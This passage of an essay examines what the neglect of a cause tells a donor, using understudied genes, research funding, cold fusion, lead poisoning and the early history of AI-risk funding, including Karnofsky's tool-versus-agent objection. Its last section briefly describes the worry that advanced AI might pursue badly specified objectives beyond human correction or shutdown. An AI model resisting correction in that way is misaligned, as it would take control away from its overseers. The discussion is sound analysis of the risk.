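Attention did track importance to some extent. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as others to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or a strong sensitivity to damaging mutations. But they received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. If we treat the chance of being important as a rough measure of V and attention as F, the formula V/F implies that the next paper on a neglected gene would do about 2.6 to 4.3 times as much good as one on a heavily studied gene. This leaves out differences in difficulty, which could shrink or remove the advantage.

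For many genes, the original difficulty has probably gone. No paper had focused on 27% of the genes, but Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could guide experiments on 83% of those. Nobody followed up C1orf106, the gene with the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, until shortly before 2018. Stoeger and colleagues warned that working on little-known genes could endanger junior scientists' careers. Grants meant for exploratory or innovative research did not correct the imbalance, and 5% of genes still accounted for half of the resulting publications.

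### Noticed and then dropped

Scientists had come across most of these little-studied genes but left them out when they wrote up their work, so a failure to detect the genes was not the main reason for their neglect. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked at 148 studies that had measured the activity of a great many genes at once. Between them, these studies found significant changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts mentioned only 161, which were much better studied than the rest.

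Experts may neglect a gene without having judged it unpromising. A team can highlight only a few of its results, and across four types of experiment, the best predictors of which genes it chose were how many papers already existed on a gene and whether a public catalogue stocked a plasmid for it (a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene). These factors reflect how convenient a gene is to study, and are hardly any guide to whether the others would be worth the effort.

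Avoiding less-studied genes may not even help scientists' careers. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on these genes have typically been cited more than papers on popular ones. This doesn't prove that a scientist would benefit from switching to an obscure gene, because people may publish on such genes mainly when they have found something striking. For the large studies, the choice of genes seemed to make no difference to citations.

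A shared medical goal doesn't necessarily change these habits. Richardson and colleagues report that a US government programme on Alzheimer's disease had identified a set of genes as promising targets for treatment, and that 44% of them had never appeared in the title or abstract of any paper on the disease. According to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, researchers early in the pandemic also largely ignored genes that genome-wide data linked to COVID-19 unless those genes were already well studied. It was too soon to know how many of the ignored genes mattered, or whether other teams had already begun work on them.

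### Research money and disease

Research funders could correct scientists' habits by directing money towards the greatest medical need. Stoeger and colleagues tested whether the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does this by estimating how much of its grant money had gone to each gene. A model based on the genes' physical features and the history of research on related genes predicted their ranking by funding with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73. The disease links alone gave a correlation of 0.43.

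NIH money does go disproportionately to genes with known links to disease, but these links explain little more of the funding once we account for how familiar a gene is and how easy it is to study. The correlation of 0.43 may also overstate how much funders respond to disease links. Scientists discover more links for the genes they study most, so some of the correlation probably arises because funding leads to the discovery of links.

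By Coefficient Giving's figures, cancer attracts about 12 times as much research funding per death as tuberculosis. Deaths are a crude measure because they leave out the victims' ages and the suffering of survivors, and cancer may offer more good research opportunities. But an outsider who judged the importance of the two diseases by their research budgets would be badly misled, much as with the tropical diseases that drug companies ignored.

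### Problems with no line of attack

Scientists can have good reason to leave an important problem alone if they see no way to solve it. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble", meaning that a good scientist looks for the most important problem they have a real chance of solving. In a talk about his years at Bell Labs, the mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues did not work on antigravity, time travel or teleportation, which would have been worth enormous sums, because nobody had any idea how to begin. Hamming did not consider a research problem important unless there was a reasonable way to attack it, however much good a solution would do.

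On this view, we should expect scientists to neglect a problem if it is intractable, and an outsider who ignored that evidence could waste years. Scientists have strong reasons to judge tractability correctly, since they can lose a grant or a job if a project produces nothing. They also learn quickly when they are wrong, because their experiments fail. A scientist who overestimates how much a problem matters to the world faces no comparable penalty and gets no comparable feedback.

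But scientists usually judge only whether one laboratory, with today's methods and a few years of funding, could get a publishable result. A problem may fail that test and still be tractable for a donor who can pay for new instruments or fund several teams for a decade. The judgment can also go out of date, as it did for many of the neglected genes. And if people work only on problems they already know how to approach, nobody may be looking for ways to approach the others.

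### What the absence of scientists tells a donor

A donor should therefore treat scientists' absence from a cause mainly as evidence about its tractability. Suppose a cause has a 50% chance of being important and, independently, a 50% chance of being tractable, so the chance of both is 25%. Five research groups with the right skills have each looked at it and declined. Like the evaluators described earlier, each group would have a 60% chance of declining if the cause were tractable and a 95% chance if it weren't, and none of them considers its importance to the world.

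If the groups judged independently, their refusals lower the chance that the problem is tractable to about 9%. The chance that it is important stays at 50%, so the chance of both falls to under 5%. (If they had all rejected the problem because their laboratories lacked the same instrument, the fall should be much smaller.)

Suppose a small trial succeeds, and that this result was 20 times as likely if the problem is tractable as if it is not. The chance that the problem is tractable rises to about 67%, and the chance that it is both important and tractable rises to 33%, which is higher than before anyone declined. New evidence that the problem harms far more people than anyone realised would raise the chance of both to only 9%, even if it made the problem's importance certain.

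Advocates for neglected causes often respond to doubts with more evidence of importance, because it is easier to find. Repeating how much ill health ageing causes doesn't help much, since most of the scientists who stay away already know that and doubt that anyone can do much about it. The fall in blood lead levels in Bangladesh was more persuasive, because it answered the doubt about tractability.

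## Finding out why a problem was left alone

Scientists may leave a problem alone because they think nobody can solve it, or because no supplier sells the materials they would need to study it. In both cases, an outsider sees that hardly anyone publishes on the problem. But only scientists' doubt that the problem can be solved is a reason to think less of the cause. Someone who finds out why a problem is neglected can therefore judge that reason directly and disregard the neglect itself.

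### How a known reason replaces the fact of neglect

One piece of evidence screens off another if, once we have it, the other makes no further difference to our estimate. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, gives the example of a sundial and an atomic clock. A sundial helps people tell the time, but it is no help to someone who has just read the atomic clock. Neglect is like the sundial here. If R is the reason why nobody supports a cause, then

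P(promising | R and neglected) = P(promising | R)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of causes are promising. Of these, funders back 60%, examine and reject 10%, and never examine the other 30%. Of the unpromising causes, funders back 5%, examine and reject 65%, and never examine the other 30%. A neglected cause is one that funders rejected or never examined, so 40% of promising causes and 95% of unpromising ones are neglected.

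| What a donor knows about a cause | Share of neglected causes | Chance that the cause is promising |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is neglected | 100% | 9.5% |
| Nobody examined it | 36% | 20% |
| Funders examined and rejected it | 64% | 3.7% |

The 9.5% is a weighted average of the two figures below it. A donor who learns that nobody examined the cause should go back to 20% and not mark it down at all for neglect, because the lack of examination already explains why so few people work on it. A donor who learns that funders rejected it should go to 3.7% and not lower the figure again for neglect.

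This works only if R is specific enough. In the example, people overlook promising and unpromising causes equally often. If they instead tend to skip causes that look unpromising at a glance, the fact that nobody has examined a cause is mild evidence against it. For example, if 20% of promising causes and 40% of unpromising ones were unexamined, an unexamined cause would have an 11% chance of being promising.

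R also has to be the real reason, and people can't always explain their own judgments. In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead retells a story about a folk remedy on Java for children with night blindness. Villagers dropped juice from lightly roasted lamb's liver into the child's eyes. They then fed the child the rest of the liver, which is rich in vitamin A, but they didn't think of the meal as part of the treatment. Anyone who judged the remedy by the villagers' explanation would have thought it useless and rejected something that worked.

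For this reason Beckstead favours giving somewhat more weight to what capable people think and less to the reasons they give. A programme officer with 20 years of experience may be right that a field is hopeless and still argue for it poorly. Beckstead notes that some very successful people disagree with him, including Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, who wrote that he never cared much about others' conclusions, only about the reasoning behind them.

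A donor can test whether a funder's stated reason for declining a cause is the real one by meeting the objection and seeing whether the funder still declines. If a foundation says it declined because there was no trial, and it still declines after a successful one, then the missing trial wasn't the whole reason. When a good judge gives a weak argument for refusing, the donor should give the refusal less weight, but shouldn't dismiss it without some check like this.

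### Questions that identify the reason

The most useful thing to find out is who examined the problem, if anyone did. Lewis distinguishes a surprising absence of expertise from a surprising error by experts. For example, public health researchers know a great deal about what smoking does to people, but usually much less about nicotine on its own. An outsider could easily assume that the field had covered both. An absence of expertise is much easier to claim than an error, because the outsider needs only to show that nobody looked, rather than explain why people who know more got the answer wrong.

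The people who looked may also have been experts on the wrong part of the problem. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than any existing bomb. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Astronomers who doubted that space travel was feasible agreed with the early rocket scientists about how much acceleration it would take, but the astronomers had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build a machine to produce it.

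Examiners can copy one another's opinions as well as their decisions. Suppose Adam thinks that a cause has an 80% chance of being promising, while Beatrice and Charlie each think 40%, for an average of 53%. If Beatrice has heard Adam's view and moved halfway towards it, she will say 60%, and a donor who averages the three answers will get 60%, having counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis suggests that people keep two figures, one based on their own reading of the evidence and another for what they believe after allowing for everyone else's views. A donor who consults several foundations should ask each for the first figure.

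What reviewers concluded about the problem also matters. Their doubts about one method are little evidence against other methods, and a project being too large for their budget is no evidence against the project itself.

When people reject a problem as unpromising, what they stood to gain affects how much to trust their conclusion. Beckstead expects people to try harder to be right when it is in their present interest, as it is in their jobs, than they do about politics or religion. A refusal is therefore strongest as evidence when it comes from someone who would have profited from saying yes and would soon have learned of a mistake.

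In *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky warns against being too quick to blame neglect on bad motives. He argues that an explanation of neglect makes predictions we can check, and that someone who finds a broken system everywhere they look isn't learning anything by looking. His example is babies in the United States who were dying of liver damage when it was illegal to sell a treatment called Omegaven across state lines. A cynic could say that parents would have demanded a better system if they really cared about newborn babies. If the cynic were right, we would expect few parents to go to great lengths for their children, but some drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven from a hospital in Boston and take it home.

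The same check works on causes. Suppose someone claims that funders ignore a disease because its victims are poor. If that were true, we would expect funders to also ignore other diseases of the poor that are as serious and treatable. If they fund those generously, the explanation is probably wrong, and the donor should look harder for a problem with the cause.

Finally, the reasons for leaving a problem alone may have been good at the time but may no longer hold after a new instrument, a fall in prices or a change of government. Yudkowsky tells of a dermatologist who diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and prescribed a cream that didn't cure it. He assumed that medicine had nothing better to offer. Eight years later he searched online, concluded that a fungus was probably the cause, and largely got rid of the problem with an imported shampoo. One reader replied that doctors often treat the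 most likely cause and rely on the patient to come back if that fails. The dermatologist never learned that the cream hadn't worked, so for eight years Yudkowsky deferred to a judgment that he had the evidence to overturn.

GiveWell's three questions about each cause cover much of this, but a list of active funders will omit people who considered a problem and left it. Finding them requires talking to people in neighbouring fields and to funders who have closed a programme. As GiveWell found with meta-research, even active funders can be hard to find if they use another name for their work.

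### What it is worth paying to find out

Investigation costs money that could go to a cause directly. Suppose the donor in the earlier example has $1 million. Their usual charity would do 100 units of good with it. The neglected cause would do 800 units if it is promising and none if it isn't.

Knowing only that the cause is neglected, the donor gives it a 9.5% chance of being promising, so it offers 76 units on average and the usual charity is the better choice. Now suppose that for $20,000 an investigator can find out whether anyone examined the cause:

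1. There is a 36% chance that nobody did. The cause then has a 20% chance of being promising and offers 160 units on average, so the donor funds it.
2. There is a 64% chance that funders examined it and said no. The cause then offers about 30 units, so the donor gives to the usual charity and gets 100.
3. On average the donor can expect about 121 units, or 119 after paying the investigator.

Spending 2% of the budget on the question therefore raises the expected good by 19%. The answer would be worth up to about $176,000.

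Learning why a problem was left alone is useful only if the answer could change the donor's decision. If the cause would do 400 units of good when promising, funding it would offer at most 80 whatever the answer, so the donor should keep the $20,000. If it would do 1,200, the donor would fund it without investigating, for an expected 114 units. Investigating would still be worthwhile, because it would usually reveal that others had rejected the cause, and the donor could then avoid a poor grant. That raises the expected good to 150 units, before subtracting the investigator's fee.

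Learning that nobody examined a cause is not enough to show that it is promising, since four out of five such causes in the example are unpromising. A trial that showed whether the cause was promising would raise the expected good from 160 units to 240, less the cost of the trial. For a cause that others examined and rejected, the equivalent is to repeat the test it failed. Google funded an attempt to do this in one of the best-known cases of scientific rejection.

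### Cold fusion, examined and rejected

Atomic nuclei repel each other, so fusing them normally takes extreme heat or a beam of fast particles. In 1989 two chemists claimed to have done it at room temperature in palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Berlinguette and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, recall that people hailed the claim as the future of clean energy. Other laboratories then failed to reproduce the effect, which effectively ended serious study of it.

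The answers to the diagnostic questions all count against cold fusion. Competent people examined it and concluded that the reported effect wasn't there. They also had a lot to gain from confirming it, since they would have shared in a discovery of enormous value. Lewis put the chance that cold fusion has ever occurred at about one in 100,000, citing the strong scientific consensus against it and the poor record of similar claims.

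It was less clear whether the original tests had created the right conditions. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, Michael McKubre and his colleagues at SRI International ran many experiments in the 1990s and detected excess heat only when the palladium held more than a certain amount of hydrogen. If they were right, a laboratory that used less hydrogen than this would have missed a real effect.

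In 2015 Google convened and funded a group of researchers from several institutions to re-examine cold fusion, as Space Daily reports. They suspected that the scientific community had given up too early, so they were not looking for a reason to dismiss the idea. By 2019 Berlinguette and colleagues had found no evidence of cold fusion, but they had learned more about metals that hold a lot of hydrogen. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that they still thought the earlier dismissal might have been premature.

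How much this result should lower anyone's estimate depends on how likely the programme was to detect a real effect. If it had a 90% chance, finding nothing cuts the odds that the effect is real to a tenth of what they were, whereas with a 10% chance the odds fall by only a tenth. Berlinguette told Discover that palladium packed so full of hydrogen is unstable and hard to hold steady for long enough to measure anything reliably. The group concluded that scepticism was justified but that nobody could yet rule cold fusion out entirely. That is fair, but a believer can say the same after any failure, and a claim becomes less credible as failed tests accumulate, even if each failure can be blamed on the conditions.

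In 2025 Berlinguette's team at the University of British Columbia (UBC) published a positive result on a different question. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a small particle accelerator, the Thunderbird Reactor. It fires deuterium ions at a palladium target, where some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. The team used an electrochemical cell to force more deuterium into the target. One volt achieved the loading that would normally take 800 atmospheres of pressure, and UBC reports that the fusion rate rose by 15% on average.

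The team showed that simple electrochemistry can raise the rate of fusion caused by a beam of fast ions, in a way that other laboratories can reproduce. This didn't vindicate the claim of 1989, because nobody disputes that such a beam can cause fusion. The experiment didn't produce useful energy either. Nature Asia gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, so the reactor would have to become some 15 billion times more efficient to break even. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) judged that the process was unlikely to lead to a new source of energy.

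Another result in 2026 was more surprising. The experiments in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* used palladium and titanium foils a quarter of a millimetre thick, with an electrochemical cell on one side and a vacuum chamber on the other. The researchers loaded the foils with deuterium from the cell and fired deuterium ions at them from the chamber, at lower and lower energies. Fusion should have almost stopped, but according to Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, the rate levelled off at more than a billion billion times the prediction for isolated nuclei. Even this rate is far too low for generating energy, because the prediction is so close to zero. In Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion, materials matter* (2026), the physicist Arun Persaud suggests that a better understanding of the effect might someday help engineers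 build compact neutron generators for uses such as cargo screening and medical imaging.

The scientists who rejected cold fusion after 1989 appear to have been right about the claim they tested. But researchers then avoided the whole subject, including unanswered questions about fusion in metals. A donor looking for cheap energy should treat the neglect of cold fusion as a considered rejection that has held up well. A physicist interested in how a metal affects nuclear reactions had much less reason to be discouraged, because that question was neglected largely due to the subject's bad reputation.

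Some funders have since made the same distinction. ARPA-E, a US government agency for energy research, gave Berkeley Lab $1.5 million over two and a half years to measure how often nuclear reactions occur in such metals at low energies, not to try to build a power source. Even someone who accepts Lewis's estimate could support a modest study of the original claim. If working cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion a year, a one in 100,000 chance of it would be worth $10 million a year. That is an upper limit, because Lewis was estimating the chance that the effect occurred at all, and a real effect could still be useless.

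### Lead poisoning and asteroids

Lead poisoning has no comparable history of public failure. The harm is well established, and the fall in blood lead levels in Bangladesh reduced the doubt about whether the problem is tractable.

The evidence from Bangladesh compares one country before and after the authorities acted, so other changes may have contributed, and success with turmeric doesn't guarantee success with other sources of lead. Still, a donor who has this evidence can learn little more from low funding about the chance of dealing with contaminated spices. Funders may never have considered the problem, in which case their absence wasn't evidence of how hard it was to solve. If they stayed away because they thought it was hopeless, they were at least partly wrong.

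Lead has also become less neglected. In its first year, Coefficient Giving's fund spent roughly three to four times what all philanthropists gave each year before 2024. If the earlier donors kept giving, total funding rose about four- or fivefold, and under the formula V/F the good done by the next dollar fell by the same factor. A donor who still uses the old figure will overrate the cause, even if the original reasons for supporting it were sound.

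Karnofsky found that asteroid detection already had substantial funding by 2013, so it would be a mistake to assume it was neglected. Astronomers can calculate the path of each large asteroid they find, and nearly every one turns out to be no threat for a long time, so the work steadily reduces what is left to worry about. A donor might reasonably decline to fund more of it, but that would not be evidence that the first searches were a bad idea or that strange-sounding risks in general are unpromising.

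### Why the cases people remember are a poor guide

The share of these causes that turned out well is not a reliable success rate, because people write about a neglected cause when it succeeds, or when it fails as publicly as cold fusion did. A charity that works on an obscure problem for three years, achieves nothing and closes will leave very little record.

Suppose people have taken up 1,000 neglected causes and 20 succeeded. If we hear of 90% of the successes and 2% of the failures, we know of 18 successes and about 20 failures. Nearly half of the cases we know of are successes, although the true success rate is 2%.

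Beckstead makes a similar point by comparing successful people who ignored conventional wisdom to gamblers. The gamblers who won the most probably used risky strategies, but so did those who lost the most. Lewis thinks that even the best-regarded contrarians resemble venture capitalists, in that their bold guesses are right more often than chance but still usually wrong. Some of them may just have been lucky. Cases such as lead and cold fusion can teach a donor which questions to ask about a neglected cause, but the donor needs other evidence to estimate its chance of success.

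### When nobody can find the reason

Often the donor asks all these questions and learns little. Nobody remembers considering the cause, no review exists, and the few people who respond say vaguely that it doesn't seem promising. The donor then has to decide how much to trust their own analysis, given that the neglect might reflect other people's judgment.

Lewis argues for a strong form of epistemic modesty, which means giving your own opinion no more weight than the opinion of anyone else equally well placed to judge. Suppose Adam and Beatrice know equally much about trees, but Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a particular tree is an oak and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. A bystander who knows nothing else about the tree should settle on 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has any reason to think the other is more likely to be mistaken.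 Averaging also reduces error. If ten people make independent guesses that are right on average, the average of their guesses is typically off by about a third as much as a single guess.

When the others are experts, Lewis thinks an amateur should defer to them almost completely. An amateur who spots a bias in the experts still has to answer the question "How are you better?" Showing that economists are ideological isn't enough, because amateurs have ideologies too and know less economics. Even a drug company that wants a favourable trial can get one more easily if the drug works, so its results still depend partly on whether it does.

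Beckstead recommends believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. This leaves room to disagree with what the group believes now, because it may lack your evidence. If you have noticed something that others missed, you should usually be able to convince a fair number of them, and failing to do so is a warning that you may be wrong. Persuading them is a better test than winning the argument. A brilliant creationist could beat an ordinary high school student in a debate about evolution, but that should hardly change the student's mind.

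Yudkowsky thinks that modesty of this kind makes people ignore what they can see. In *Living in an inadequate world* he describes how he once panicked that his girlfriend was having a stroke because she saw asymmetrical blobs of colour. The emergency room staff were unconcerned, and it turned out to be her first migraine. The professionals knew much better than he did that time, but not in the case of the dandruff. He concludes that the gap between his doctors' competence and his own varies so much that he has to check each time, and that a general rule about who should defer to whom would often be wrong.

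He also answers Lewis's question about being better by saying that you may not need to be. People who asked why his research institute expected to do better than academia seemed to think it was claiming to be cleverer. He meant that the institute lived on individual donations, so its staff could do long and risky projects without competing to publish. An outsider can also disagree with an institution without making discoveries, often just by working out which side is right in an existing dispute between experts. He compares this to picking the likely winner among four runners in a 50-kilometre race, rather than winning it.

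Even judging which side of a dispute is right is hard to do reliably, as the disagreement over Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan example shows. Yudkowsky, who had sided with the Bank's critics, wrote that output had been falling until the Bank began to create much more money in 2013, and then grew by 2.3%. Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* found that, apart from the global recession, output hadn't been falling. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, the trend didn't clearly change afterwards, and inflation didn't begin a sustained rise towards the Bank's 2% target until 2022. Barnett didn't think the Bank was wrong to create more money. But if the effects are this hard to see, the episode is poor evidence that an outsider can recognise such mistakes with confidence.

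Much of this dispute concerns questions on which experts have stated a view. If nobody has examined a neglected cause, there is no expert opinion to defer to. Lewis accepts that this is true of some subjects, including catastrophic biological risks, which he has studied. Even then, he suggests asking whether a crowd of reasonable people would agree with you if they looked into the subject, and consulting experts in the nearest established fields.

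For a neglected cause, the disagreement is mostly about how likely it is that people have already looked into the cause and rejected it without saying so. In the numerical example, the chance was 64%. Someone who shares Lewis's outlook might put it at 90%, which would leave the cause with a 5% chance of being promising. Someone who has studied the incentives, as Yudkowsky recommends, and found that nobody had a reason to look might put it at 50%, which gives a 12% chance. Neither figure is high enough to justify giving the cause the whole $1 million, because the choice is between a possible 800 units of good and a certain 100. To justify that, the chance of a hidden rejection would have to be below about 46%.

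Neglect is weaker evidence against running a small trial. Beckstead thinks his case for deference is weakest for bets that could do a lot of good, would lose little if they failed, and would produce results within a reasonable time. He would make a few such bets even if he couldn't convince others first. Many pilot projects in neglected causes fit that description. Publishing a dangerous method or releasing an organism into the wild does not, so the fact that capable people have held back from doing so deserves much more weight.

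Lewis can support the same trials, because he separates what people believe from what they investigate. If everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything, so he is glad for people to pursue ideas they admit are probably wrong. When a contrarian and a sceptic can't agree, he suggests a wager. They hire an expert to read the contrarian's argument, and the sceptic pays the fee if the expert's opinion moves significantly towards the contrarian's. Otherwise the contrarian pays.

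## How the inference was applied to early work on AI risk

Until about 2015, hardly anyone worked on the risks of advanced AI, and donors who heard about the subject had to decide how to interpret that neglect. The worry was that machines might one day become far more capable than people while pursuing badly specified objectives. People might then be unable to correct or stop them, with results as bad as human extinction.

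### Two institutes and less than $2 million a year

As late as 2014, two organisations did almost all of this work. One was the donor-funded Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. It wanted to develop a theory of how to give a powerful AI goals compatible with human ones. The other was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and his colleagues mostly studied broader questions of strategy.

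Both institutes were small. The Singularity Institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080, and it lost $118,803 to theft that year. Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that the two institutes together spent $1.75 million in 2014, and that spending across the field then rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. In 2016, more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme on AI safety.

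Farquhar counted only work explicitly meant to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He left out mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software because he couldn't easily judge its relevance or find its budgets, though some of it might turn out to be relevant. His figures for companies are rough, since he guessed how much time each researcher spent on safety and assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher. The field was tiny even if he missed several times as much as he found.

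### The argument that real experts weren't worried

According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, most people around 2007 responded by asking why nobody believed in AI risk except cranks on the Internet. Over the next few years, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were concerned. People then usually responded that some academics and businesspeople might worry, but experts in the field did not.

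Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) is a clear example of this reasoning. Its author noted that Gates, Hawking and Musk had not, as far as he knew, worked substantially on AI, and then quoted four people who had. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the fear confused intelligence with autonomy. Michael Littman of Brown University said it was unrealistic to expect computers to suddenly wake up and turn on us. Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, said that most people who asked how to keep a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers. Andrew Ng, chief scientist at Baidu, said that few people he talked to thought the field was on a path to conscious machines.

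The inference applied the efficient-markets argument to AI risk, with AI researchers in the place of informed traders. These researchers were capable, could hardly have missed the idea, and understood the technology better than anyone else. They had laboratories and grants, and a catastrophe would kill them too. Almost none of them worked on the problem, so by this argument the worry was probably mistaken or premature.

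Some experts worried too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has pointed out that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky all raised concerns. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), the donor Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, urging other developers to listen to Yudkowsky. But neither a few worried experts nor four sceptical quotations can show whether other experts had considered the idea and rejected it, since a writer can find four people on either side of most questions.

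Even if AI researchers had considered the subject and stayed away, their reasons might have differed. They might have thought that the risk was unreal, that it was real but distant, or that nobody could yet do anything useful about it. If the risk is unreal, V is close to zero and will stay there. If it is real but distant, donors might do better to wait. If nobody can yet do anything useful about it, one good research idea could change that.

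### Karnofsky looks for the missing objection

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. By the time he wrote a post for GiveWell (2010), he believed that AI carried enormous risks and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate.

He explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had felt unqualified to judge the institute's arguments, so he looked at who endorsed them. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did, and he considered this the most important fact about the institute. He inferred that there were probably strong arguments against its concerns, though he didn't know what they were. He was also put off because the institute's staff seemed to think they might build a general AI themselves, well ahead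 of everyone else.

In 2011 Karnofsky began looking for the experts' objection, and thought he had found it in the difference between tools and agents. A tool works out which action would best achieve some result and shows the answer to a person. An agent works out the same thing and then takes the action. Google Maps is a tool that scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought almost all software worked as a tool or could easily be made to, so advanced AI could too. Supporters of the institute had no good answer when he raised the point, while his friends in technical fields often found it intuitive.

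Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, raised this objection and two others. First, he thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design of a superintelligence with supposedly friendly goals, switching it on would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, because nobody could have tested the theory first. Second, he doubted that general AI would arrive in a sudden jump. He thought that if more specialised systems came first, they would change the world so much that earlier theory would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use, and gave a probability of over 90% that the institute's central concept would prove irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

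A 90% chance of irrelevance wouldn't have ruled the work out, because it only divides V by ten, and the work received so little money that it could still have compared well with a cause that had 100 times the funding. Karnofsky's more serious charge was that the institute was encouraging people to build agents when tools would be safer. He thought that if the institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk. In that case V is negative, and a small F is not a reason to give.

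Some of the institute's supporters argued that, despite all this, the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success was enough to justify supporting it. Karnofsky rejected that reasoning and noted that the institute's most prominent people did too.

Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation itself, citing the theft, its few measurable achievements and its lack of impressive endorsements. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, replied that these complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. GiveWell had examined and turned down only one organisation, and Karnofsky wrote in the same essay that reducing the risk of global catastrophes was a fairly promising cause, so his refusal was not a judgement on the whole subject.

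### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 GiveWell began to ask researchers directly, as in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*. By June, Karnofsky suspected that action might well be useful, and that the field's inactivity didn't reflect good reasons for thinking action unnecessary.

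That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people. Karnofsky thought its message was similar to what the Singularity Institute had been arguing without much success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and none of the AI researchers among the critics used his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After hearing reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in early 2015, he concluded that the strong hidden objections did not exist.

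The book's reception was a reasonable test, because experts with strong objections now had a good reason to state them. Suppose, for illustration, that Karnofsky started out 70% confident that such objections existed. Suppose also that he had an 80% chance of coming across one by 2015 if they existed, and a 10% chance of finding some weaker objection convincing if they didn't. Finding nothing convincing should then have lowered his confidence to about 34%.

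But people who think an idea is silly rarely write careful rebuttals. If strong objections had only a 40% chance of reaching him, his confidence should have fallen only to about 61%. His sources were also not very independent. He relied on friends and on reports from a conference about these same risks, and he said he was growing more inclined to trust arguments from the effective altruism community, which had introduced him to the subject.

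Karnofsky had also learned more about the technology, and this weakened his objection regardless of what the experts thought. He came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, made it hard to see how a system reached its conclusions, so people might not be able to inspect its reasoning, as he had once assumed they could.

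Karnofsky decided that he had been wrong to assume that every important topic has a community of experts. The risks from AI involved both technical and social questions, weren't clearly relevant to any practical problem of the day, and didn't fit naturally into any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. AI researchers were perhaps like Lewis's explosives experts, whose knowledge didn't extend to nuclear weapons. Once Karnofsky believed that few AI researchers had examined the question, their neglect of it gave him no further evidence that the cause was unpromising.

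Karnofsky (2016) publicly summarised this change of view in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. By then he considered the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists. He said he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument was wrong, and would need less proof before concluding that experts hadn't engaged with it. He would still not back a strange idea without investigating it thoroughly. However, a single case is weak evidence for a general rule.

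For a while he had also wondered whether the evidence that persuaded him had persuaded everyone else, so that the cause was no longer neglected. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. Farquhar estimated that spending nearly quadrupled from 2014 to 2016. Under the formula V/F, an additional dollar in 2016 therefore did about a quarter as much good as in 2014, unless V had risen.

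### The panel that did examine the question

Karnofsky's explanation can't apply to all AI researchers, because one prominent group had discussed the risk at length. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI at the request of its president, Eric Horvitz. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Ng and Etzioni. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months and then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The organisers chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to consider the dangers of altering genes.

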